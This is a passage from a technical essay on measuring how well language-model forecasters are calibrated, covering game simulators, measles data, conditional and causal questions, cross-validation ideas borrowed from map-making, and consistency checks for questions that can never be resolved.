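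In Freeciv, the models' forecasts averaged 31% on events with true probabilities of 5% to 95%, where the true average was 50%. On rarer events, their forecasts averaged 21% and the true average was 2%. The models seem to underestimate likely events and overestimate rare ones, but sorting questions by true probability would produce some of this pattern for any forecaster who sees only part of the game. If 20% is the right forecast for a group of events that look alike in the report, it will be too high for the rare ones and too low for the others. The combined set of 1,100 questions is a fairer test, although the experimenters chose its mix of probabilities too. On that set, the models' average excess Brier score was 0.135, slightly worse than always answering 50% (0.125) and much worse than the baseline (0.075).

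Errors on numerical questions grew with the horizon. In Freeciv, the models' average excess error rose from 0.35 at turn 90 to 0.82 at turn 210. The excess score subtracts the game's randomness, so randomness alone can't explain the rise. However, the quantities being forecast also grow during the game, so errors of the same relative size count for more at later turns. The baseline's error grew by about the same factor between those turns. The models' full score was about 3.3 times the baseline's at both turn 90 and turn 210, and up to 4.8 times in between.

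Micropolis gives clearer evidence that models do worse relative to the baseline at longer horizons. Their average excess error on numerical forecasts rose from 0.028 at three game years ahead to 0.050 at ten, while the baseline's rose from 0.032 to 0.042.

### Upper percentiles that are too low

A 75th percentile forecast of 20 cities means a 25% chance of more than 20. Over many forecasts, outcomes should exceed the stated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time, averaged over the 24 models.

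The institute then looked for the same error in real data, using weekly measles counts from US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. There were 1,339 state-seasons, each covering one state from one late summer onwards. Models saw 12 weeks of counts and forecast the following weeks. At 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the models' stated 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The rate was above 25% for all 28 models. The error also appeared in a smaller matched set in which the models were told what the numbers were.

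Part of the measles result may come from the researchers choosing outbreaks when they could see how each season ended. They kept a season only if its peak reached at least 50 cases, which excludes seasons in which measles barely spread and a low forecast would have been right. The 1,339 series also come from only 35 seasons, and outbreaks in neighbouring states are related. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 25% and 82%, so the models probably set their upper percentiles too low.

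This is the best evidence so far that a simulator can reveal a calibration error that also occurs in real forecasts. But an error in one direction on some quantities doesn't imply the same error on others. The June version asked about civilizations' treasuries, which often collapse. By turns 240 to 270, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile. Raising the upper percentiles, as the results for city counts and measles would suggest, would not have fixed the treasury forecasts and might have made them worse.

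### When stronger models do worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* compares models' capabilities with their CRPS on quantities that can grow fast and then collapse. It uses the same kind of Freeciv question as the June version. In the table, a positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

| Data | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | +0.67 (turn 90) | −0.42 (turn 270) |
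| Measles | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The proposed cause is that stronger models recognise exponential growth more reliably but then predict that it will continue for too long. Suppose weekly cases have just doubled from 50 to 100. A forecaster who expects them to keep doubling every week will predict about 105 million weekly cases after 20 weeks. A cruder forecaster who adds 50 each week will predict 1,100. If the outbreak peaks and falls back to 2,000 by then, the forecaster who recognised the exponential growth will have a far larger error.

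To test this, the researchers generated 50 epidemics from a standard model in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention reduces transmission. The language models saw only unlabelled numbers from the growth phase. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. On series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61), so the drop alone doesn't explain the result.

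The errors were in the upper part of the forecasts. On the four Freeciv quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the stated 90th percentile dropped from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed.

A comparison within the Llama 3.1 family suggests that training after the initial language modelling also contributes. At the longest horizon, this further training made the 70-billion-parameter model's errors at least ten times larger on 41% of the synthetic epidemics, and the 405-billion-parameter model's errors at least ten times larger on 63%.

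The pattern also appeared in COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2008 crash and prices during hyperinflations, with correlations of −0.54 to −0.67. Those three are weaker evidence because the researchers chose them knowing that the growth had ended. A forecaster that gives continued growth a reasonable probability looks worse on such series than it would on a fair sample. The measles seasons have less of this problem because nobody chose them for their severity.

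Influenza did not show the reversal. On 50 recent US regional series, more capable models did slightly better (+0.14, p = 0.50), and on older epidemics the correlation was +0.22 across only seven models. The suggested explanation is that flu doesn't overshoot enough, since even the most explosive of the older epidemics overshot by a median factor of only three. With so few models, these figures can't rule out a weak reversal, but the recent data are hard to reconcile with a reversal as strong as the one in the synthetic epidemics.

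Several results limit the finding. Telling the models what the numbers represented changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and one sentence saying that the series tracked a communicable disease changed the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Such context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

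The scoring rule also matters. More capable models did better overall on Freeciv yes-or-no questions (+0.45), and they still did better when the researchers converted the same numerical forecasts into yes-or-no ones (+0.50). A Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecast that is too high by a factor of a million scores no worse than any other confident miss, whereas CRPS grows with the size of the error.

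The current version of *ForecastBench-Sim* did not reproduce the reversal in Freeciv. With newer models, capability and accuracy on numbers had a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. Those horizons stop at turn 210 and the questions leave out the treasury, so the two results don't strictly conflict. In Starsim, where infections also rise steeply and then decline, the correlation was +0.75. The Starsim report stated the transmission rate and the number of people, so a model could work out when the epidemic would run out of people to infect. Stronger models seem to do worse mainly when they see numbers without any information about why growth might end.

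The two measles findings, that upper percentiles are too low and that stronger models set them too high, can both be true because the first depends on how often forecasts miss and the second mostly on how far they miss. The CRPS penalty on a 75th percentile is proportional to 0.75 times the miss when the outcome is higher and 0.25 times the miss when it is lower. For example, a model might give a 75th percentile of 600 cases for eight seasons and 50,000 for two others, when all ten seasons end with 1,000 cases. Outcomes exceed its 75th percentile 80% of the time, so it looks too low. But the eight low forecasts add up to a penalty of 2,400, and the two high ones to 24,500. Raising every upper percentile would improve the first measure but would not reduce most of the penalty.

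### Conditional and causal questions

A *conditional* question asks how likely $Y$ is if $X$ happens. A *causal* question asks how likely $Y$ would be if somebody made $X$ happen. As the mask mandates showed, these can have different answers. In a simulator, both are simple to compute:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{replays with both } X \text{ and } Y}{\text{replays with } X}$$

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \text{share of replays with } Y \text{ after setting } X \text{ in the saved game}$$

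Some evidence suggests that conditional questions are harder for language models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports, from conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditionals, as if they didn't fully grasp the concept. His account is second-hand and gives no figures or model names. The experts he spoke to thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute was working on a new benchmark.

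In the Freeciv replays, models first answered a question, such as whether Ghana and the Sammarinese would agree to a cease-fire by turn 120. They then learned one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that the Rhenish had gained at least four cities, and answered the question again. There were 400 such pairs of question and fact.

Learning the fact didn't improve the models' forecasts on average. Their excess Brier score was 0.119 after the update, 0.002 worse than if they had kept their first answers. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved too much. The average forecast changed by about 17 points, while the true probability changed by about 7.

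The worst updates were those where the fact and the question concerned the same quantity. For example, a model might learn that a civilization had lost three cities and then have to forecast its number of cities. These updates made the score 0.053 worse on average, while updates on all other pairs of facts and questions made it 0.006 better.

Most of the models' error was present before they saw any condition. A forecaster who knew the true probability of each event and ignored the condition would have scored 0.015. A poor score on conditional questions is therefore hard to attribute to a failure of conditional reasoning. An experimenter has to ask each question with and without the condition, as the institute did here, and compare the results.

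Starsim tests causal questions. In the mildest of its four epidemics, 431 people have caught the disease by day 20. On day 21, a vaccination campaign reaches some share of the population and cuts each vaccinated person's risk per exposure by 95%. Replays of the epidemic show the campaign's effect.

| Share vaccinated | Median new infections by day 40 | Median new infections by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
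| None | 1,669 | 2,824 |
| 25% | 863 | 1,383 |
| 50% | 388 | 494 |
| 90% | 55 | 55 |

All 23 models with complete answers beat the baseline that ignores the vaccine, and 22 beat their own forecast for the unvaccinated epidemic, so nearly all made some use of the intervention. Their average excess error was 1.08 with 25% vaccinated, about the same as their 1.13 with no vaccination. But vaccination reduced infections by roughly a quarter to a half, so the causal forecasts were somewhat worse relative to the size of the outbreak. These results come from four epidemics that differ only in how easily the disease spreads.

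These scores measure error in the forecast number of infections, not in the estimated effect of the vaccine. Suppose a model predicts 2,000 infections by day 40 without vaccination and 1,200 with 25% vaccinated. Both numbers are more than 300 too high, but the difference between them is 800, close to the true difference of 806. This might be a very good forecast for a policymaker deciding whether to vaccinate, but it would get a poor score. Scoring the difference directly would measure how well models estimate causal effects.

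The June version changed the Freeciv games themselves, by switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change. But in a separate pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, telling the model about the switch to a republic worsened its Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360. Adding an "if" clause with no real content gave a score of 0.165, so the conditional wording alone didn't make the forecasts worse.

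Alexander describes a way to get causal forecasts from conditional ones. To learn whether a Democratic victory would hurt the economy, one could ask for forecasts under every combination of background conditions, such as a war or an earlier recession, and compare victory with defeat under the same conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. The comparison is causal only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the economy, and real data can't confirm that it does. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. An experimenter could test the method in a simulator by changing the saved game and observing the true effect.

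### Simple rules and a complicated world

One objection is that simulated worlds have much simpler rules than the real one. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed scripts and don't adapt as people would, and Starsim's simulated people never change their behaviour during an epidemic. The rules are also public, so the models' training data may describe them, whereas no such description exists of what determines the number of deaths from a future pandemic. Models can also be given much better information than they would have in reality. The Starsim report contains everything needed to solve the standard epidemic equations, which gave an answer within 12% of the true median every time. Only seven of the 24 models beat that calculation on the unvaccinated epidemics.

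Drawing on his conversations at the institute, Alexander replies that the differences between question types may still carry over. Real questions are harder than questions about a game, but the step from ordinary to conditional to causal questions isn't obviously larger or smaller for real questions than for a game. A transfer gap is also a difference, so difficulty that affects both groups equally cancels out.

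The evidence for this reply is thin. Even within Freeciv, adding a condition made forecasts anywhere from clearly worse to slightly better, depending on how the condition related to the question, so no single number from the game could describe the effect on conditional forecasts in general. The institute's experiments also compare scores without fitting a correction on one type of question and testing it on another. A sensible start would be to run that test across simulators, for instance by checking whether the gap in scores between ordinary and causal questions in Freeciv predicts the gap in Starsim. If the gap differs between two simulators, there is little reason to expect it to hold in the real world.

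## How closely the splits match real uncheckable questions

A transfer gap on resolved questions is useful only if it is close to the gap on unresolvable ones. *Fidelity* is how closely the two match. If $U$ is a set of unresolvable questions, $H$ is the held-out group and $C$ is the random control, then the measured gap is $E(f,H) - E(f,C)$ and the gap we want to know is $E(f,U) - E(f,C)$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the control and leaves $E(f,H) - E(f,U)$. Fidelity therefore depends on whether the forecaster is as wrong about the held-out questions as about the unresolvable ones, and a better control can't improve it.

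For some questions, $E(f,U)$ doesn't exist because the question has no true answer. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" has none until someone decides what counts as weakness, so a forecaster has no error on it for a proxy to match. Whether a government made a secret decision does have a true answer, so a probability for that claim can be good or bad even if nobody ever finds out.

### What fidelity requires

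Suppose an experimenter sorts questions by observable features $z$, such as topic, difficulty and forecast horizon. Let $P_S(z)$ be the share of questions in set $S$ with features $z$, and $e_S(z)$ the forecaster's average error on them. For any error measure that is an average over questions, such as the Brier score,

$$E(f,H)-E(f,U) = \sum_z \big[P_H(z)-P_U(z)\big]\,e_H(z) \;+\; \sum_z P_U(z)\,\big[e_H(z)-e_U(z)\big]$$

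The first sum comes from differences in features between the held-out and unresolvable questions. An experimenter can calculate it from the graded held-out forecasts and the text of the unresolvable questions, as long as the held-out set includes every combination of features that appears in the unresolvable set. The second sum is zero if errors depend on the features in the same way in both sets. It contains $e_U(z)$, which nobody can calculate without the missing answers. Careful matching can bring the first sum to zero, but the second can still be any size.

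Suppose there are two sets of 100 claims, and each claim says that hackers will break into a particular company within 90 days. The companies in the first set are legally required to disclose break-ins, so those claims can be checked. The companies in the second set have no such duty and keep break-ins secret, so those claims can't be checked. Both sets have the same topic and time horizon, and experts rate them as equally difficult. A forecaster that has learned from news reports how often companies admit to break-ins gives every claim a 20% probability. Hackers break into 20 companies in the first set, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on those claims. They break into 45 companies in the second set, where security is weaker, so the forecasts there are 25 percentage points too low, though nobody ever learns this.

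Adding "has a duty to disclose" to the list of features would reveal the mismatch but not correct it. No resolved question concerns a company without that duty, so the experimenter cannot measure the forecast error for such companies.

### What every split leaves out

Every held-out question from the real world resolved, had criteria clear enough for someone to settle it, and came from a person or program that expected an answer. These requirements can exclude many questions. For the training set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Further filters, such as those for leaked answers and numerical answers, left 7% of the original candidates. For the test set, the researchers kept only questions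 that a model with web search could answer correctly, which removed another 15% of the candidates. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes some of the questions that most resemble unresolvable ones.

The choice of subjects also depends on who keeps records. In their paper on evaluation pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts. They add that models can still learn something general from a skewed benchmark. The image collection ImageNet, for instance, has far too many dog breeds, but models trained on it learn visual features that are useful elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that this happens with forecasting benchmarks.

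These omissions don't all bias the gap in the same direction. Clear criteria probably make it too small, because on a vague question the forecaster also has to guess what would count as a Yes. Selection by outcome can bias it in either direction. An excess of Noes among the unanswered questions, as with the TIME covers, hurts a forecaster whose probabilities are too high and helps one whose probabilities are too low. Choosing questions that are expected to get an answer favours subjects with many past cases, which makes the gap too small. But people seldom ask about near certainties, so the gap will be too large for the many uncheckable claims that are as easy as whether someone in Rome sneezed on the day Caesar died.

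The table gives the likely net effect for each kind of split. These are judgments, since measuring the effects would require the missing answers.

| Split | Measured gap is probably | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Of unknown direction | Well-recorded events make it too small, and missing months of background make it too large |
| Subject area | Too small | The language model has still read about outcomes in the held-out subject |
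| Difficulty | Too small for hard uncheckable questions, too large for easy ones | The hardest questions never get an answer, so no split contains them |
| Time to resolution | Too small for distant questions | The longest horizon with answers is much shorter than the one of interest |
| Simulated world | Of unknown direction | The rules are simpler than in reality, but also less familiar to the model |

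Leaving out a subject area withholds much less information than is missing for real uncheckable questions. When an experimenter leaves out elections, the recalibration is done without election results, but the underlying language model was still trained on text about thousands of past elections. The model could not have been trained on a comparable record of what AI systems internally believe, because none exists.

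The entry for time to resolution assumes that calibration keeps getting worse as that time grows, which isn't true of every forecaster. It also assumes that the experimenter waited for the whole window to pass, because logical leakage could otherwise distort the gap in either direction.

Simulated worlds avoid one of the omissions, because the experimenter can reveal every answer. The other two remain, because a program can settle only questions that have exact criteria, and the experimenter asks only questions the program can settle.

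### A method from map-making

Environmental scientists have a similar problem when they map something like forest biomass. They measure it at a limited number of sites, train a model on the measurements, and use the model to predict the values everywhere else. The sites often cluster in convenient places, so the model has to make predictions for places unlike those where scientists have checked its predictions.

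Environmental modellers usually estimate a model's error by dividing the sites into folds, hiding one fold at a time, and predicting it from the others. The result depends heavily on how they choose the folds. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a biomass map of central Africa whose model appeared to explain 14% to 53% of the variation, depending on the evaluation method.

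If the folds are random and the sites are clustered, most hidden sites have a training site close by, so the test is too easy. *Blocked* folds hide whole regions. *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 100 simulated landscapes. Models trained on one landscape and applied to the others had an average error of 0.715. Random folds gave an estimate of 0.440, and blocked folds gave 0.664 on average over many settings. Blocking did well there because the models were applied to entirely new landscapes. When the places to predict lie among the training sites, blocked folds usually make the test too hard and overestimate the error.

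In *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) describe how a newer method, *kNNDM* (k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching), adjusts the folds to the task.

1. For each place that needs a prediction, measure the distance to the nearest training site.
2. Group the training sites into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters, and merge the clusters into the desired number of folds.
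3. For each candidate set of folds, measure the distance from every site to the nearest site in another fold.
4. Choose the candidate whose distances have the distribution most similar to the one from step 1. The measure of similarity is the *Wasserstein distance*, the area between the two cumulative curves.

For a map of plant species richness in South America, random folds gave an estimated error of 24.2 species and kNNDM gave 33.3. The estimated share of variation explained was 71% with random folds and 47% with kNNDM. Nobody knows the map's true error, so this comparison shows only that the choice of folds affects the estimates.

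Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM on simulated biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true values. They repeated the test 100 times for each of four arrangements of training sites. kNNDM gave reliable estimates when the sites were random, when they missed some areas, and when they were clustered. When all the sites lay in a different region from the places to predict, both kNNDM and blocked folds underestimated the error, even though their distances matched the task much better than those of random folds.

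That last arrangement is the most like unresolvable questions. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting predictions and error estimates to an *area of applicability*, which contains the places whose characteristics are no further from the training data than those tested in cross-validation. They don't trust the error estimate outside it. A similar rule for forecasting might give no error estimate for many of the questions people care about most.

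### The same method with questions

For forecasting questions, the distances could come from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses one number per question. Suppose there are six resolved questions, with two about elections at 0 and 1, two about epidemics at 4 and 5, and two about AI benchmarks at 9 and 10. Three unresolvable questions are at −3 (who would have won an election under different rules), −4 (what a politician privately intends) and 15 (what an AI system believes). Their distances to the nearest resolved question are 3, 4 and 5.

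| Folds | Distances to the nearest question in another fold | Wasserstein distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair divided between two folds | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| One fold per subject | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.17 |
| Elections in one fold, the rest in another | 3, 3, 4, 4, 8, 9 | 1.17 |

Of these three candidates, kNNDM would choose one fold per subject, which is the leave-one-domain-out test. Suppose each point represents several hundred questions, and the forecaster's calibration error is 4 points when the pairs are divided and 11 points with one fold per subject. The experimenter would use 11 points as the estimate for the unresolvable questions. If those questions had been at 2, 6 and 11, each would have been 1 away from a resolved question, and the estimate would have been 4 points.

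Distance is informative on maps because nearby places tend to be alike. An experimenter can test whether this also holds for questions by checking whether calibration on resolved questions worsens with distance from the nearest question used for fitting. If it doesn't, there is no reason to match distances. Even if it does, two questions can have nearly the same embedding but very different errors. For example, the questions about disclosing and silent companies differ only in the company's name.

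Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, correct for the mismatch by weighting the hidden sites. If $L_i$ is the error at site $i$ and $g(T_i)$ lists the site's features, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i\, g(T_i) = m, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $m$ is the average of the same features over the whole map. With questions, $g$ could record topic, difficulty and horizon, and $m$ would come from a list of unresolvable questions. The weights match the total for each feature separately. This takes less data than matching every combination of features, but can miss a difference that lies in a combination.

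Their simulations show why matching distances alone may not be enough. In one arrangement, the training sites were concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient, and the noise variance quadrupled from one end to the other. Matching distances, with kNNDM or with weights, left the error estimate biased. Weighting by both distance and position on the gradient removed nearly all of the bias.

Brenning and Suesse also mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. Weighting typically gave error estimates 15% to 35% lower than the other methods, because most of the map is rural and easier to predict. Places without measurements are therefore not always harder to predict, and the same could be true of questions without answers. But the weighted estimate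 was only about as informative as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

Brenning and Suesse suggest extending the method to time-series forecasting, with forecast horizon as one of the features, but they tested it only on maps. They warn that the target may be hard to define when conditions keep changing or when the events of interest are rare and extreme. For questions that cannot be checked, someone would have to choose a list of questions to represent the target, and a different list could give a different estimate.

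Unlike forecasters, map-makers can measure a random sample of places across the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues regard this as the only unbiased way to estimate a map's accuracy and call every kind of cross-validation a proxy.

### Can a classifier tell the questions apart?

Brenning and Suesse also tried weights from a classifier, a program trained to tell two sets apart. The same kind of classifier can test how well a held-out group matches the unresolvable questions, without needing any answers. The experimenter mixes equal numbers of questions from each group, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its AUC on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference between the groups.

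If the classifier gives question $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of being unresolvable, the weight for that question is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. A held-out question with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 1, one with 80% gets 4, and one with 99% gets 99. When a few questions have weights that large, the held-out and unresolvable sets barely overlap, and the weighted estimate depends almost entirely on those few questions.

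Resolved questions often end with a precise deadline and a named source, so a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.99 from format alone, without finding any difference that affects forecasts. Rewriting all the questions in one format would remove some of these clues.

It also helps to train the classifier to tell questions in the random control from unresolvable ones, and then apply it to the held-out group. Suppose the average probability of being unresolvable is 10% for the control, 90% for the unresolvable questions and 30% for the held-out group. On this crude scale, the held-out group is a quarter of the way from the control to the unresolvable questions. If the held-out group also averaged 10%, the split would have changed something unrelated to whether questions get answered, and a large transfer gap on it would be weak evidence about unresolvable questions.

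A low AUC is weak evidence that a split matches the real uncheckable questions. The classifier may be bad, and even a perfect one compares only the questions, so it can't detect whether the forecaster's errors differ between two sets that look the same.

### Logical consistency

Anyone can check whether forecasts obey the rules of probability without knowing what happened. If a forecaster gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%, the two forecasts are wrong by a combined total of at least 10 points, because the true probabilities must add up to 100%. The same check works for counterfactuals and private intentions as well as for elections.

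Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. The conditional check, for example, requires that the probability of $A$, multiplied by the probability of $B$ given $A$, equal the probability of both. To score violations, they treat the forecasts as market prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For a claim with probability $p$ and a negation with probability $q$, it is

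$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

If two forecasts should total 100%, forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the total by 10 points, but they score almost six times as high because errors near 0% and 100% are more serious. A second measure compares the violation with the random noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling.

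They then tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate, using models from 2024 on questions taken from prediction platforms or generated from news articles. The table gives correlations between the trading measure and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
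|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both claims true ("and") | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one claim true ("or") | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the noise-based measure, the correlations for all ten checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Some correlation is unsurprising because better models tend to be better at everything. But Paleka and colleagues report that error rates on the exam benchmark MMLU had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency seems to measure something about forecasting beyond general ability. However, there were only about a dozen forecasters, and several were the same model with a different prompt. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.49 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

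These correlations compare forecasters on the same questions. Estimating fidelity requires comparing one forecaster's results on two sets of questions, which the study didn't include. If a model violates the consistency rules much more often on unresolvable questions than on held-out ones, that is good reason to suspect its errors are larger there too. Equal consistency on both sets is much less reassuring, because consistent forecasts can be wrong by any amount. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks.

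Consistency also becomes less informative when it is optimised for. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on the other checks or on the Brier score.

The study also includes a set of 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports two different results on this set for OpenForecaster-8B, the forecasting model trained on news questions. The main text gives an improvement over the original model of 44% on the trading measure and 19% on the noise-based one, while the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The smaller figures are more credible because they agree with the appendix's results for the ten separate checks.

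The results for the separate checks are mixed. Violations of the "and" check fell by 75% on the trading measure, while violations of the negation check rose by 46%. On the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best in the earlier study, the model improved by 15% on one measure and 2% on the other. Training had clearly improved this model's forecasts of news events, yet its overall consistency changed only slightly. Consistency is probably not sensitive enough to show moderate changes in accuracy.

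### Combining several splits

Since each split has different weaknesses, an experimenter could run all of them. If a forecaster stays calibrated when the date, subject, difficulty and horizon change, and also in a simulated world, then any failure on unresolvable questions must come from something that none of those tests changed. A failure on a split is informative even when the split is a poor match for the real questions. If a forecaster becomes poorly calibrated on next year's elections, people have a reason to distrust its probabilities about the next century, even if its calibration error differs in size between the two.

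The gaps from separate splits can't simply be added. A forecaster might lose 5 points on hard questions and 5 on distant ones, but 20 on questions that are both. Unresolvable questions often differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so it would be better to hold out questions that combine these differences, but there are few of them. If a fifth of 10,000 questions are hard, a fifth are distant, a fifth come from the held-out subject, and the three features are unrelated, only 80 have all three.

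An experimenter can also use resolved questions to test the reasoning behind the combination. They could measure the gaps for a few dozen forecasters on the date, difficulty and horizon splits, and check whether those gaps predict the gap on a subject that was left out. If three known shifts don't predict a fourth, there is little reason to think they predict the shift to unresolvable questions.

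All the real held-out questions got answers, so running more splits doesn't test forecasts on questions that never get them. This is the argument against relying on any proxy. Afrin and Shihab prove that accuracy on unanswered questions can't be guaranteed without an assumption about those questions, and their proof applies to any number of splits. Sarma and colleagues make a related objection about forecasts of human-level AI, arguing that forecasters may be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. They offer no measurements of such a difference, but they cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They recommend using forecasts of human-level AI to choose scenarios worth preparing for, without relying on the exact probabilities.

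No set of splits can certify a forecaster for unresolvable questions, but splits can still provide some evidence. Judging next year's forecasts by last year's record also requires an assumption that nobody can prove in advance, and people accept it because it has often held. Researchers could build a similar record for the assumption behind a proxy by testing it on questions that are unresolvable now but will get answers later. They can freeze a model, record its forecasts on questions due in 2028 or 2034, publish the gap predicted from today's splits, and compare it with the real gap when the answers arrive. They could also use declassified government files, which answer some questions about secret decisions decades later. A model trained before the release could forecast those answers. These questions would still be a selected group, because governments choose what to release.

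Counterfactual questions can never be given such a test outside a simulator. Anyone who uses a model's probabilities on them has to state an assumption about the calibration error, for instance that it is at most twice the worst gap on any split. If that gap is 12 points, the true frequency behind a 30% forecast could be anywhere from 6% to 54%. The forecast can settle a decision only if the decision would be the same anywhere in that range.
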